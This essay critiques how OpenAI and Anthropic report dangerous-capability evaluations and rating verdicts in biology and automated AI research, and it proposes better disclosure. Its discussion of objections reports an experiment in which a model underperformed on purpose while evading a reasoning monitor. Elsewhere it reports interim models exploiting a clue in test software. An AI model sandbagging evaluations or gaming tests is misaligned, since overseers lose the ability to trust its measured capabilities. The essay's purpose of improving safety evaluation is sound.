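The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that the company "used to assess" each rating from "additional informational assessments". Other developers should do the same, so that readers can see which results determined the rating. An informational result may still conflict with the others. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements. A report should explain why a result like that did not change the rating, whichever heading it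 appears under.

Counting how many tests exceed their thresholds is the simplest way to combine the results, but a poor one, because it treats a near miss like a total failure and gives too much weight to tests that overlap. Two results that each multiply the odds of danger by 20 together multiply them by 400 only if the tests are independent. If both tests require the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the second result adds much less evidence.

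Anthropic uses a different method for novel chemical and biological weapons, where its CB-2 threshold is the ability to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses the company considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1. This kind of rule-out argument is sound, because a model with unreliable judgement cannot replace a good specialist, however quickly it reads papers.

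The results for Mythos 5.2 show where the argument needs more detail. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that producing the experts' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two exercises, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses, and Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but he reasonably asks what higher number would have changed it. If a feasibility score of 5 would have been enough, Anthropic could have said so beforehand.

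### Astra's High rating in biology

OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about whether a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI thinks the main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed. It therefore uses four tests of that skill, each with an indicative threshold taken from expert performance.

| Test | Questions | Score | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold | Source of the threshold |
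|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% | The experts' most common answers |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists |

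Astra's unadjusted scores are above the threshold on two tests. When OpenAI counts refusals as successes, Astra is above the threshold on three, because its tacit-knowledge score rises from 63.33% to 90%.

On 60 questions, the two scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. Astra would have reached the 80% threshold if it could have answered 10 of those 16 questions correctly. This seems likely unless those questions were much harder, since it got 38 of the other 44 (86%) right. OpenAI's count of three therefore looks fair, even though the 90% figure is probably too high.

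ProtocolQA is the only test on which Astra stayed below the threshold after the adjustment. OpenAI took published laboratory procedures, introduced serious errors and asked how to fix them. For a score of 45.37% on 108 questions, an approximate 95% interval is:

1.96 × √(0.4537 × 0.5463 ÷ 108) ≈ 0.094

This gives a margin of about 9 points either way, or a range from 36% to just under 55%, which barely includes the 54% threshold. The formula assumes one attempt per question, but the unadjusted score corresponds to 44.67 right answers, so OpenAI must have averaged over several attempts. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, so the real interval would be a little narrower and might not reach 54%.

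The threshold is uncertain too. With only 19 scientists, the 80th percentile depends mostly on the fourth- and fifth-best scores, and a different group of 19 could easily have produced a threshold several points away. On TroubleshootingBench, with 12 scientists, the threshold depends largely on the third-best score.

Even a ProtocolQA score clearly below the threshold would not rule out the High level. An adviser as good as an ordinary laboratory scientist might be enough for a novice, who doesn't need one that outperforms four-fifths of scientists with doctorates. OpenAI designed its thresholds so that passing one serves as a warning, and a model that falls short could still be dangerous. A comparison with what a novice can work out using a search engine would be more useful for ruling the ability out.

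Astra did worse than strong experts on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published procedures, but much better than they did on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones. One would expect the opposite from a model that learned from published text. The marking of the open-ended answers might explain this, if the ProtocolQA answer key rejects fixes that would have worked. OpenAI gives no explanation alongside the scores. A few sentences from a specialist who had read the answers marked wrong would have helped.

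The virology test is the strongest evidence for the rating. It has the most questions, virologists wrote and reviewed them, and Astra scored well above the threshold before any adjustment. SecureBio ran the same test separately and got a similar score. This result alone would have given OpenAI good reason to apply the High safeguards.

But the written tests do not show that a novice with Astra's help would succeed in the lab, so OpenAI's precautionary rating in the detailed assessment fits the evidence. OpenAI says it also drew on red-teaming and earlier laboratory studies, but doesn't give the results of those studies in that assessment. A short summary of those results would probably have been more informative than another written test, since the laboratory studies come closest to measuring what the threshold describes.

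### What a saturated test can still show

OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three tests with scores above their thresholds. It believes the tacit-knowledge test "could be saturated" and that TroubleshootingBench "may be approaching saturation". A saturated test no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones because they all score near the top.

If some of a test's questions or answers are faulty, the highest score a model can realistically get may be well below 100%, so scores of 63% and 48% could be close to the top. OpenAI had this problem with OPQA, an older test of AI research skills, and stopped using it after finding that models could not solve some of the problems under the test conditions. OpenAI should publish its estimate of the highest achievable score on the biology tests and explain how it made that estimate. Without this information, it is difficult for readers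 to check the claim that the tests are saturated.

A high score still counts after a test becomes saturated. If Astra does better than most experts on a test, that remains true after every other new model has done the same. But the developer can no longer use the test to measure further growth, and cannot realistically expect to use it to rule out the ability in a later model.

Retiring tests also distorts the count. If OpenAI had already retired the two tests, Astra would have been above the threshold on one test out of two instead of three out of four. The case for a High rating would have looked weaker even though the model was the same. A developer that retires a test should therefore carry its result forward and treat the earlier finding as valid unless new evidence contradicts it.

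Replacement tests may not last long either. OpenAI retired two older cyber tests because models had saturated them. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

Readers should be most suspicious when a company replaces a saturated test with a harder one and then reports that the model falls short. OpenAI introduced its current tests of AI research with GPT-5.6, partly because an older coding test, Monorepo-Bench, was becoming saturated. It found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High in AI self-improvement. That may well have been right, but a near-perfect score on a test of a dangerous ability is some evidence that the model has it, and the developer needs to explain why passing the old test was not enough. Running both sets of tests on the same model would let readers compare them.

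### Automated AI research

Thresholds for automated AI research are harder to test than those for biology because they concern the pace of a whole organisation's research, which no exam can measure. In biology, a developer can at least write questions about the skill an attacker lacks.

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of three areas with "mature evaluations", according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework's April 2025 version. In that version, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is about the same as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. Anthropic's threshold sounds considerably higher, since it requires a model to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of a large research team.

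#### OpenAI's case from tasks

OpenAI relies mainly on five tests that resemble its researchers' work. Apart from fixing bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, the model had to:

- write faster low-level code for OpenAI's own chips (KernelGen 1P)
- cut the time needed to train a small language model on one graphics processor (NanoGPT)
- improve an open model within five hours (PostTrainBench Lite)
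- solve 72 machine-learning problems from public competitions (MLE-Bench Revised)

The NanoGPT score is the share of training time that the evaluated model saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the small model in a little over a quarter of the original time. OpenAI correctly warns that doing well on this task doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the largest scale, but that limitation also makes it hard to know what any score on the task would establish.

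OpenAI concluded in September that Astra did not reach High, but its written discussion mentions an indicative threshold only for the debugging test. For the chip code, it reports that Astra "performs strongly". Readers can't tell from this how OpenAI got from five results, some of them good, to "does not reach", or whether one more strong result would have changed the verdict.

In November OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High and GPT-6.2 Sol does not. According to Mowshowitz's description of the new card, OpenAI now labels debugging and chip code "Initial Stage" evaluations and the other three "Secondary Stage". The names suggest that models should pass the first two earlier, which begins to explain how the tests relate to each other.

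Mowshowitz calls the increase in the NanoGPT score a huge jump. He also says Astra and Sol are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but differ substantially on several other tests. The task results therefore probably distinguished the two models better than the index did. He doesn't think the five tests give a great picture, but considers them good enough when OpenAI combines them with what its staff have learned from using the models. OpenAI should report that experience as evidence, with some account of who used the model and for what.

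#### Anthropic's case from its own pace of work

Anthropic gave three grounds for its negative determination on Opus 5.5: it had not seen a sustained doubling in its pace of development, it judged the model far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and outside tests supported its conclusion. Its November determination on Mythos 5.2 again depended partly on how much the model speeds up work inside the company.

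| | OpenAI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Reaches High | Does not reach the threshold |
| Main kind of evidence | Scores on research tasks | Judgement about the effect on Anthropic's own work |
| What outsiders can examine | Task descriptions and scores | The company's reasoning and METR's partly redacted estimate |
| Main weakness | Short tasks may not predict an effect on the whole company | The pace of research is hard to measure, and its causes are harder |

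The verdicts don't contradict each other, since the thresholds differ. Anthropic's company-wide measures are closer to what its threshold describes, because they look directly at whether AI has accelerated the company's research. OpenAI's task tests are easier to check. A full case would need both, with task tests for early warning and company-wide measures for the final judgement.

Staff surveys can produce a very different result from other ways of estimating the company-wide measure. METR's figure of 1.9 compares how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are improving with their earlier rate. Staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

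Both figures could be roughly right. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, a job that took 100 hours now takes about 54, making the whole job about 1.8 times as fast. The other half might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next. The figures also cover different periods, and people may be bad at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

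The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, which leaves a lot of room for error. A developer that uses a survey as evidence should publish the question, the number of people who received it, the number who replied, and the model the respondents were using. It should also state whether respondents knew their answers could affect a safety rating. Staff who want the company to release its model have a reason to play down the effect, while enthusiasts may be more likely to answer.

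Trends avoid some of these problems, but a threshold of "2× acceleration" is incomplete until the developer defines how it measures the pace of research, what earlier period it compares with, and how long the change has to last. The developer must also define how it separates the effect of AI from other things that can speed up research, such as extra computing power and staff.

In the dispute over Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz used METR's estimate against Anthropic's verdict, but the estimate of 1.9 is for the total acceleration, and METR attributes most, but not all, of that to AI. If AI accounted for two-thirds of the increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.6, which is further below a doubling. Mowshowitz later suggested that some of the change in Anthropic's trend may reflect the company catching up with OpenAI and shifting its focus.

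Anthropic's case is therefore stronger than the headline figure suggests. But METR also found that AI's contribution was growing, and METR's 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to support an unqualified negative determination.

### The complaint that the evidence doesn't support the verdict

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that companies usually failed to explain why their results, which often seemed to show strong capabilities, meant that a model was safe. One of his examples was OpenAI's o3, which matched or beat experts on several biology tests but which OpenAI still rated below High.

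This objection applies less to Astra's biology rating. OpenAI now publishes a threshold and an expert comparison for each of the four tests, and it gives the higher rating when most results exceed their thresholds. Readers can see most of the reasoning, so they can dispute it. The objection still applies to negative verdicts, particularly on AI research, where the reports make it much less clear what result would have been too high.

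Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's close decisions under its scaling policy "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up a little with each model, and somebody then decides whether the latest one has crossed the threshold. He says the decisions are good most of the time, but worries that a series of small increases never forces anyone to decide that the total has become too large.

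I think the criticism is mostly right, although judgement is unavoidable. No formula can combine a virology exam, a staff poll and a laboratory trial into a rating. A mechanical rule would also be easy to game, since a company could choose tests that its model would fail. But a company can make its judgement public by writing down what it expected, what surprised it and how much each result changed its opinion.

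Anthropic has answered part of the complaint, though it was responding to METR, not to either critic. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its scaling policy.

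McCandlish's argument justifies withholding the methods behind the acceleration, but not the structure of the decision, since a competitor would learn very little from knowing what rate over how many months Anthropic would count as a doubling. McCandlish also wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026) with a verdict that depends on the size of that speedup.

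A company could meet most of these objections in one paragraph without revealing anything useful to a rival. With invented figures, it might read:

> We judge that the model does not reach our threshold for automated AI research, and put the chance that we are wrong at about one in ten. In January, before we tested the model, we decided that to reach the threshold, AI would have to double our rate of progress for three months in a row. Our best estimate for the past three months is a factor of 1.6, with a 95% range of 1.2 to 2.3. Staff reported much larger gains on their own tasks, but we gave this less weight because most of them still spend half the week waiting for experiments. The model did better than we expected at choosing which experiments to run. If that continues, we expect to change this verdict.

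An outsider could object that three months is too long to wait, or ask to see the staff survey. After the next quarter, they could also compare the new estimate with the old one.

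## Saying what would raise the rating

A developer that rates a model below a threshold should also report what the model still can't do, how far it is from the threshold, and what result would have raised the rating. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the model is years from the threshold or whether its successor may cross it within three months, as Astra's did in AI self-improvement.

People outside the company need this information most. A health ministry may take two years to build up its laboratories and train staff to handle an outbreak. If it first learns of the danger when a company announces that a model has crossed the threshold, most of that work will come too late.

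### Conditions that would overturn the verdict

STREAM asks developers for such "falsification" conditions, and gives full marks only if they also state whether they registered the conditions beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. None of the three reports in the 2025 comparison met even the minimum.

McCaslin and colleagues show what they want with a sample text from an invented developer, which gave its conditions to the British and American government testing institutes before it ran any tests. It would raise the model's risk level if at least three of these were true:

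- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model than without it.
- Red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs the next level of safeguards.

A rule like this lets readers see how close a model is to a higher rating, which they couldn't learn from the label "medium risk" alone. Suppose the model beats the experts on three benchmarks, novices gain 24 points, and four of ten panel members want stronger safeguards. The model meets one condition and is close to meeting two more, so a fairly small improvement could raise its rating.

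The sample rule has two weaknesses that a developer shouldn't copy. First, mild results can outweigh an extreme one. If novices gained 80 points and the panel was unanimous, the model would still meet only two conditions. Adding a second, much higher cutoff that is enough by itself to raise the rating would fix this. Second, the red-teaming condition measures the safeguards rather than the model. That is acceptable in a rule for overall risk, but in a capability rating such as OpenAI's, good filters could hide a dangerous ability.

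The EU Code calls for a broader disclosure, covering the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. That justification depends on more than test scores. It may also depend on a classifier screening every conversation, on only vetted users having the less restricted version, or on the model being unable to operate laboratory equipment. A developer therefore needs to list separately the results that would raise the rating and the events that would undo the decision to release, such as a new jailbreak, which can do so without changing the rating.

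Anthropic's correction of its February 2026 risk report shows what the second list is for. When Anthropic published the report, its classifiers against biological misuse were not running on contractors' conversations. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

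If the February report had said "this judgement assumes that our classifiers run on all conversations, including those with contractors", somebody would have had a reason to check. No list of conditions will ever be complete, though, so a developer's estimate should also account for problems it doesn't know about. Anthropic concluded from the discovery that other unknown problems of the same kind were more likely than it had thought.

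### Astra's distance from Critical in biology

OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, so it also had to explain why the model is not Critical. A model is Critical in biology if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts the results of real experiments, and sets an indicative threshold for each.

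| Test | What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | How well altered shells of a harmless virus assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 protein function | How changes to a human protein affect what it does | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well certain bat viruses enter cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
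| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (lower is better) | Which mutations appear in viruses that infect bacteria | Not stated in the text | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI gives scores for both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version on three of the tests, and the table shows the better of the two. The helpful-only version did better on cell entry (0.45 against 0.42) and on co-evolution (12.58 against 13.13, where lower is better), but worse on protein function (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI is right to use the better score, because an attacker who got past the safeguards could benefit from whatever the model does best.

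Astra falls short on all four, but the sizes of the gaps are hard to compare because each test has its own scale. The packaging score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts every item in the right order and about 0 if it guesses. OpenAI helpfully adds that ESM-2, a free model trained on protein sequences, gets 0.288 with a simple method. Astra's share of the distance from that baseline to the threshold is therefore:

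(0.528 − 0.288) ÷ (0.600 − 0.288) ≈ 0.77

So Astra is about three-quarters of the way there, although it made no progress over Sol.

The protein score is roughly the share of the variation in the results that the model's predictions explain. Astra gained 0.10 over Sol, and two more gains of that size would bring a later model to the threshold. On cell entry Astra gained only 0.02, and at that rate reaching the threshold would take fifteen more models. Two data points are too few for a forecast, but the comparison shows that readers can learn little about timing from "below on all four".

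The co-evolution test scores the model on the probabilities it gave to mutations that later appeared, using a logarithmic scale. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over the mutations, as is usual, a gap of 3.18 is large, because a model at the threshold would typically have given each of those mutations about 24 times the probability that Astra did.

### How many crossings would mean Critical

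OpenAI reasons that Astra does not need to be treated as Critical because it is below the threshold on every test. The card has no rule for what OpenAI would have concluded if Astra had crossed one, two or three thresholds.

This omission matters more than any individual score, because readers can't tell which of the four distances count. If crossing one threshold is enough, Astra is 0.072 away from Critical, on the packaging test. If a model has to cross all four, Astra must also raise its cell-entry score from 0.45 to 0.75 and close the large gap on co-evolution. McCaslin and colleagues accept a plain rule, such as "three of five", as a full explanation of how tests lead to a verdict, so one sentence stating the rule would have been enough.

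The thresholds are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges. It calls its approach preliminary and says that setting a threshold for the three newer tests "is difficult". It set those three thresholds using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. For co-evolution, it also used a baseline that predicts new mutations from those that recurred in other samples. OpenAI says only that the packaging threshold came from internal and external expert guidance.

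The card doesn't include the question OpenAI asked the 14 experts or the range of their answers. Suppose seven of them had chosen 0.45 for the protein test and the other seven 0.75. The average would be 0.60, the figure OpenAI uses, but half the experts would have put the worrying level only 0.05 above Astra's score. A small table of the answers, without names, would show how much the experts disagreed.

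The tests also cover only part of the Critical threshold. OpenAI names creative ideation and the design of new pathogens as important obstacles, but all four tests concern design. None measures creative ideation or whether the model can run an engineering cycle by itself. Poor design scores support the verdict only if a model that is weak at design couldn't reach the threshold another way, such as by using specialised software for that step.

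OpenAI seems aware of this. Its two-day workshop with 25 specialists helped it draw up a longer list of obstacles, including practical laboratory help and laboratory automation, and it plans to assess more routes to harm. In September, SecureBio found that two versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to produce workable protein designs within the limits of its design task, a hint that OpenAI's four tests may miss some progress.

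### Anthropic's list of what is missing

Anthropic describes the gap in words. It judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but can't replace the rare experts whom a team would need for a new one, as CB-2 requires. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely has original ideas. It recombines published work well, but tends to arrive at the same design however people prompt it.
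- Its strategic judgement is poor. It accepts the user's framing, makes optimistic plans, and overlooks how errors add up over a long project.
- It sometimes misreports what a paper found, although it almost never invents a citation.
- It is badly calibrated on technical matters. It states guesses as though they were firm estimates and writes plans that ignore limits on space and staff.

Such a list is useful mainly because an outside biologist can dispute it. Each item is something a world-leading specialist would bring to a team, so its connection to the threshold is clear, whereas hardly anyone could say what a cell-entry score of 0.75 would let an attacker do. But readers can't tell from the list how many original ideas the model would need to reach the threshold, or whether Anthropic would change its verdict if two of the four weaknesses disappeared.

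This is a problem because Mythos 5.1 has already passed a numerical benchmark on each of Anthropic's two automated tests for CB-2. In one, the model analyses and designs RNA sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, the biotechnology company that supplied this test, has given it to 57 skilled people since 2018. Anthropic sets two benchmarks of notable ability. The model passes the first if its average score beats the 75th percentile of those people, and the second if its average beats their best score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first on both parts of the test. On the prediction part it also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human score, but Anthropic does not report that its average did.

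Anthropic calls the test an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient". That is reasonable, since an exercise lasting a few hours shows little about whether a model could stand in for a specialist on a long project. But a model could then pass both benchmarks and still be far from CB-2, and readers couldn't tell from the test how far.

Both companies also use a virus-packaging test from Dyno, but with very different thresholds. OpenAI's is about twice the ESM-2 baseline, while Anthropic counts any average above that baseline as notable. Astra would easily have passed OpenAI's version by Anthropic's standard. The scores themselves aren't comparable, because OpenAI gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and Anthropic's main version gives it none. One company reports a model "below threshold" and the other reports a model that "exceeds the benchmark", but both reach the same negative verdict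 on novel weapons.

Some of Anthropic's other results could easily become conditions for raising the rating. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median in biology was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given any model a 4. Since CB-2 is about world-leading specialists, Anthropic could commit to reconsidering its verdict as soon as two experts independently give a model a 4.

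Another exercise is harder to reconcile with the verdict. Five teams, each with a biologist and people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. The specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario.

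That comes close to what CB-2 describes. There are good reasons not to treat it as decisive: the task was defensive, only five teams took part, and the specialists still noticed technical details that others missed. But if this result was not enough to raise the rating, Anthropic should say what would be. For example, it could say that it would treat the same outcome on three different tasks as evidence that the model has reached CB-2.

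Readers learn less about how far Mythos 5.1 is from the CB-1 threshold because Anthropic has already applied the safeguards. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are in place. In the card's summary, it states that Mythos 5.1 "has" CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it concludes only that they "may cross" the threshold.

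The automated results are mixed. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a benchmark of 0.80. On a virology exam, it scored 0.58, above the experts' average of 0.221. On another test, it met all the criteria for one target out of ten, and even the "low concern" level requires all ten. The card doesn't say which of these results, if any, would have led Anthropic to a firm yes or no.

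### When a stated gap misleads

Developers test for the most dangerous abilities with harmless substitute tasks, because a direct test could be dangerous or illegal. How far a model falls short on such a test therefore doesn't show how far it is from the threshold. OpenAI says its co-evolution test is "not directly threat relevant" because the viruses infect bacteria rather than people. A model could improve a great deal at that task without becoming more dangerous, and the reverse is also possible.

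Developers can reduce the confusion by stating whether a stand-in test is likely to overstate or understate a model's ability. OpenAI does this for the protein test. The task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably lacks the harder ability too, but a good score would be much weaker evidence that a model has that ability.

Anthropic's red-teamers mostly used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and the company suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final version's. The real gap may therefore be smaller than the one its experts saw. Anthropic also found that better prompts and software partly fix some of the weaknesses, though the lack of original ideas remained despite persistent effort. A report should identify which weaknesses a determined user could fix, because those can disappear without a new model.

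#### Tests that the developer replaces

In the Astra card, OpenAI retired two of its older tests for Critical and published their results for the last time. In one, the model had to find which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The indicative threshold was 30%. Sol had scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0.0%, so the gap to the threshold appeared to have grown.

Only one protein in each set was correct, so a model picking one at random would have been right about 20% of the time. Both models did worse than that, probably because nobody had told them how many answers were correct and they chose several or none. OpenAI then discovered that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test software. That clue alone could have raised a model's score from near zero to 20%, two-thirds of the way to the threshold, with no knowledge of biology.

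The other retired test compared Astra's DNA designs with those of a free design program. Astra's designs won 11.27% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. The test scored the designs using another AI model's predictions, not a laboratory experiment, and OpenAI worried that a better score might only mean that Astra had learned to imitate that model's mistakes.

OpenAI was right to replace both tests and to explain their flaws. But replacing a test normally breaks the trend, because the new one has no earlier results. OpenAI partly avoided this by running Sol on at least two of the three new tests.

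Anthropic also plans to drop the test on which Mythos 5.1 met the criteria for only one target out of ten, because it doubts that the results indicate much about real danger. Results on both remaining kinds of automated test for known weapons are above their benchmarks, so the next report may seem to show a model closer to CB-1 even if nothing else has changed. Anthropic should remind readers in that report that it dropped the test.

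#### Thresholds that the developer rewrites

A developer can also change the gap by changing the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August risk report replaced simpler definitions with more detailed ones, and the threshold for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other scenarios.

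The ratings from Anthropic's biologists show why the wording matters. Most thought Mythos 5.1 saves an expert meaningful time. If the model let a team that already has its specialist work twice as fast, the team would be more dangerous, but the model would be no closer to CB-2 as Anthropic now defines it, because it would not have replaced anyone. Anthropic warns that its automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive.

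More specific thresholds are usually better, because outsiders can test and dispute them more easily. The danger is that a developer will revise a threshold after seeing the result. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer would rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a release depends on the outcome.

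A developer that rewrites a threshold should publish the old and new wording together, explain the change, and state the verdict on its current models under each version. It should also distinguish rewording from new evidence, such as the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk in the same August report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a verdict changed because of the model, the evidence or the definition.

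### Forecasting the next threshold

STREAM also has a criterion on forecasts. At a minimum, the developer must say how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better prompts and tools, and how that would affect the risk. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it must look 12 to 24 months ahead, because it can't take back downloaded copies. Full marks require an explanation and a tentative prediction of when a model from the same family will reach an important threshold. The prediction can be as simple as "our next model may be close".

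A report needs to forecast both how much more users will get out of the current model and how well the next one will perform. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, the developer expects users to get about 1.3 times the current performance from the same model within three to four months, and expects its next model to perform 1.5 times as well as the current one. On the invented virus test, with its cutoffs at 40% and 70%, a model that scores 48% today would reach about 62% with better prompting, which is still in the range that calls for a laboratory trial. Its successor would score 72% and pass the upper cutoff. The developer would know to start the trial now and to have stronger safeguards ready for the next release.

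OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it is "beginning to prepare" for crossing its Critical threshold in biology and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. This is useful, and more than many companies disclose, but OpenAI gives no date or probability in that passage, so a government could not use it to decide whether to spend money this year or in 2029.

A forecast based only on released models may also start below the capability a company already has internally. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A company that doesn't want to describe an unreleased model can still say that it uses a system internally that is closer to the threshold than its released models.

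Mowshowitz would also like the risk reports to cover future models, since the August edition assesses misalignment risk only from existing ones. Forecasts about future models would be useful, even if many turned out to be wrong, as long as each report repeated the previous one's forecasts beside what happened. After three or four reports, readers would know whether a company usually expects its models to reach thresholds later than they do.

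### Objections to fixed conditions

One objection is that people optimise for whatever a company writes down. If a score of 60% raises the rating, staff under pressure to launch may settle for test settings that produce 58%. The best protection is to give the higher rating to any model that meets the conditions, while still allowing it for a model that doesn't if other evidence is worrying. STREAM also allows a developer to change a registered interpretation, as long as it acknowledges the change.

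The model itself might exploit a published threshold. Reports end up in training data, so a later model could learn which score to stay under. No one has shown a model doing this on its own initiative, but OpenAI has tested whether Astra could hide a deliberately poor performance. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when testers told it to underperform. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret.

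This is a good argument for keeping the questions secret, and perhaps for withholding the exact cutoffs until the tests are over. It doesn't justify having no conditions, since a developer can give its cutoffs to a government institute before testing and publish them with the results.

The other objection is that describing what a model lacks helps attackers by showing them what they would have to supply themselves. This is a reason to leave out technical detail, as both companies did. OpenAI published its scores and thresholds for Critical but shared its threat scenarios only with selected outsiders. Anthropic disclosed that its model makes optimistic plans, but an attacker could learn about as much by using the model for a week.

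Forecasts may also reveal commercial plans. A company can protect them by giving a six-month range instead of a launch date. That is precise enough for a ministry but of little use to a competitor.

### A gap stated well

The company in the water-supply example found that its model reaches the threshold for helping people with ordinary IT training. Suppose its framework also has a higher threshold, for a model that can carry out the whole attack with nobody directing it. With invented figures, its report could say:

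> The model does not reach the autonomous-attack threshold in version 2.1 of our framework. Working alone, it got from the office network to the pump controls in 4 of 20 attempts, and in none of 20 when a defender was watching. Its main weakness is that it doesn't notice when it has been detected. On 8 January, before testing, we told a government institute that 10 successes without a defender, or 2 with one, would raise the rating, and that other evidence could raise it too. The previous model succeeded once without a defender and never with one. Our laboratory is simpler than a real utility, so these results probably overstate the model's ability. We think there is a one-in-ten chance that better tools will take this model past the threshold by August, and an even chance that our next model, due within a year, will reach it. We will repeat the tests in May, or at once if anyone reports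 an attack in which the model acted alone.

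## Reporting the internal safety review

Once a model has a rating, someone still has to decide whether the company may use or release it, by judging whether the safeguards are good enough for that rating and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A report should describe this review as carefully as it describes the tests, because a company can test a model well and still rush the decision.

### What an account of the review should contain

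In the water-supply example, readers still don't know who thought the red-teaming results were good enough for release, or whether anyone objected. The company could tell them in a short table.

| Question | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Who reviewed the evidence? | Five specialists, two of whom had not worked on the model |
| Who decided? | The chief executive, who followed the majority of the reviewers |
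| How long did the reviewers have? | Six working days with the final results |
| What did they disagree on? | One reviewer wanted a third week of attacks on the safeguards |
| Which safeguards did they judge sufficient, and on what tests? | Refusal training and a classifier; four of thirty testers got past them in the first week and nobody did in the second |
| What risk remains? | Somebody may find a new way past both safeguards, and the company might not notice for several days |
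| What conditions did they attach? | Only vetted utility staff get the less restricted version, and the company withdraws it if anyone turns it on a real utility |

A report needs to identify both the reviewers and the person who decided, because a chief executive can overrule a committee. For Astra, OpenAI names its Safety Advisory Group and its leadership, but readers can't tell whether the group was unanimous or reluctant.

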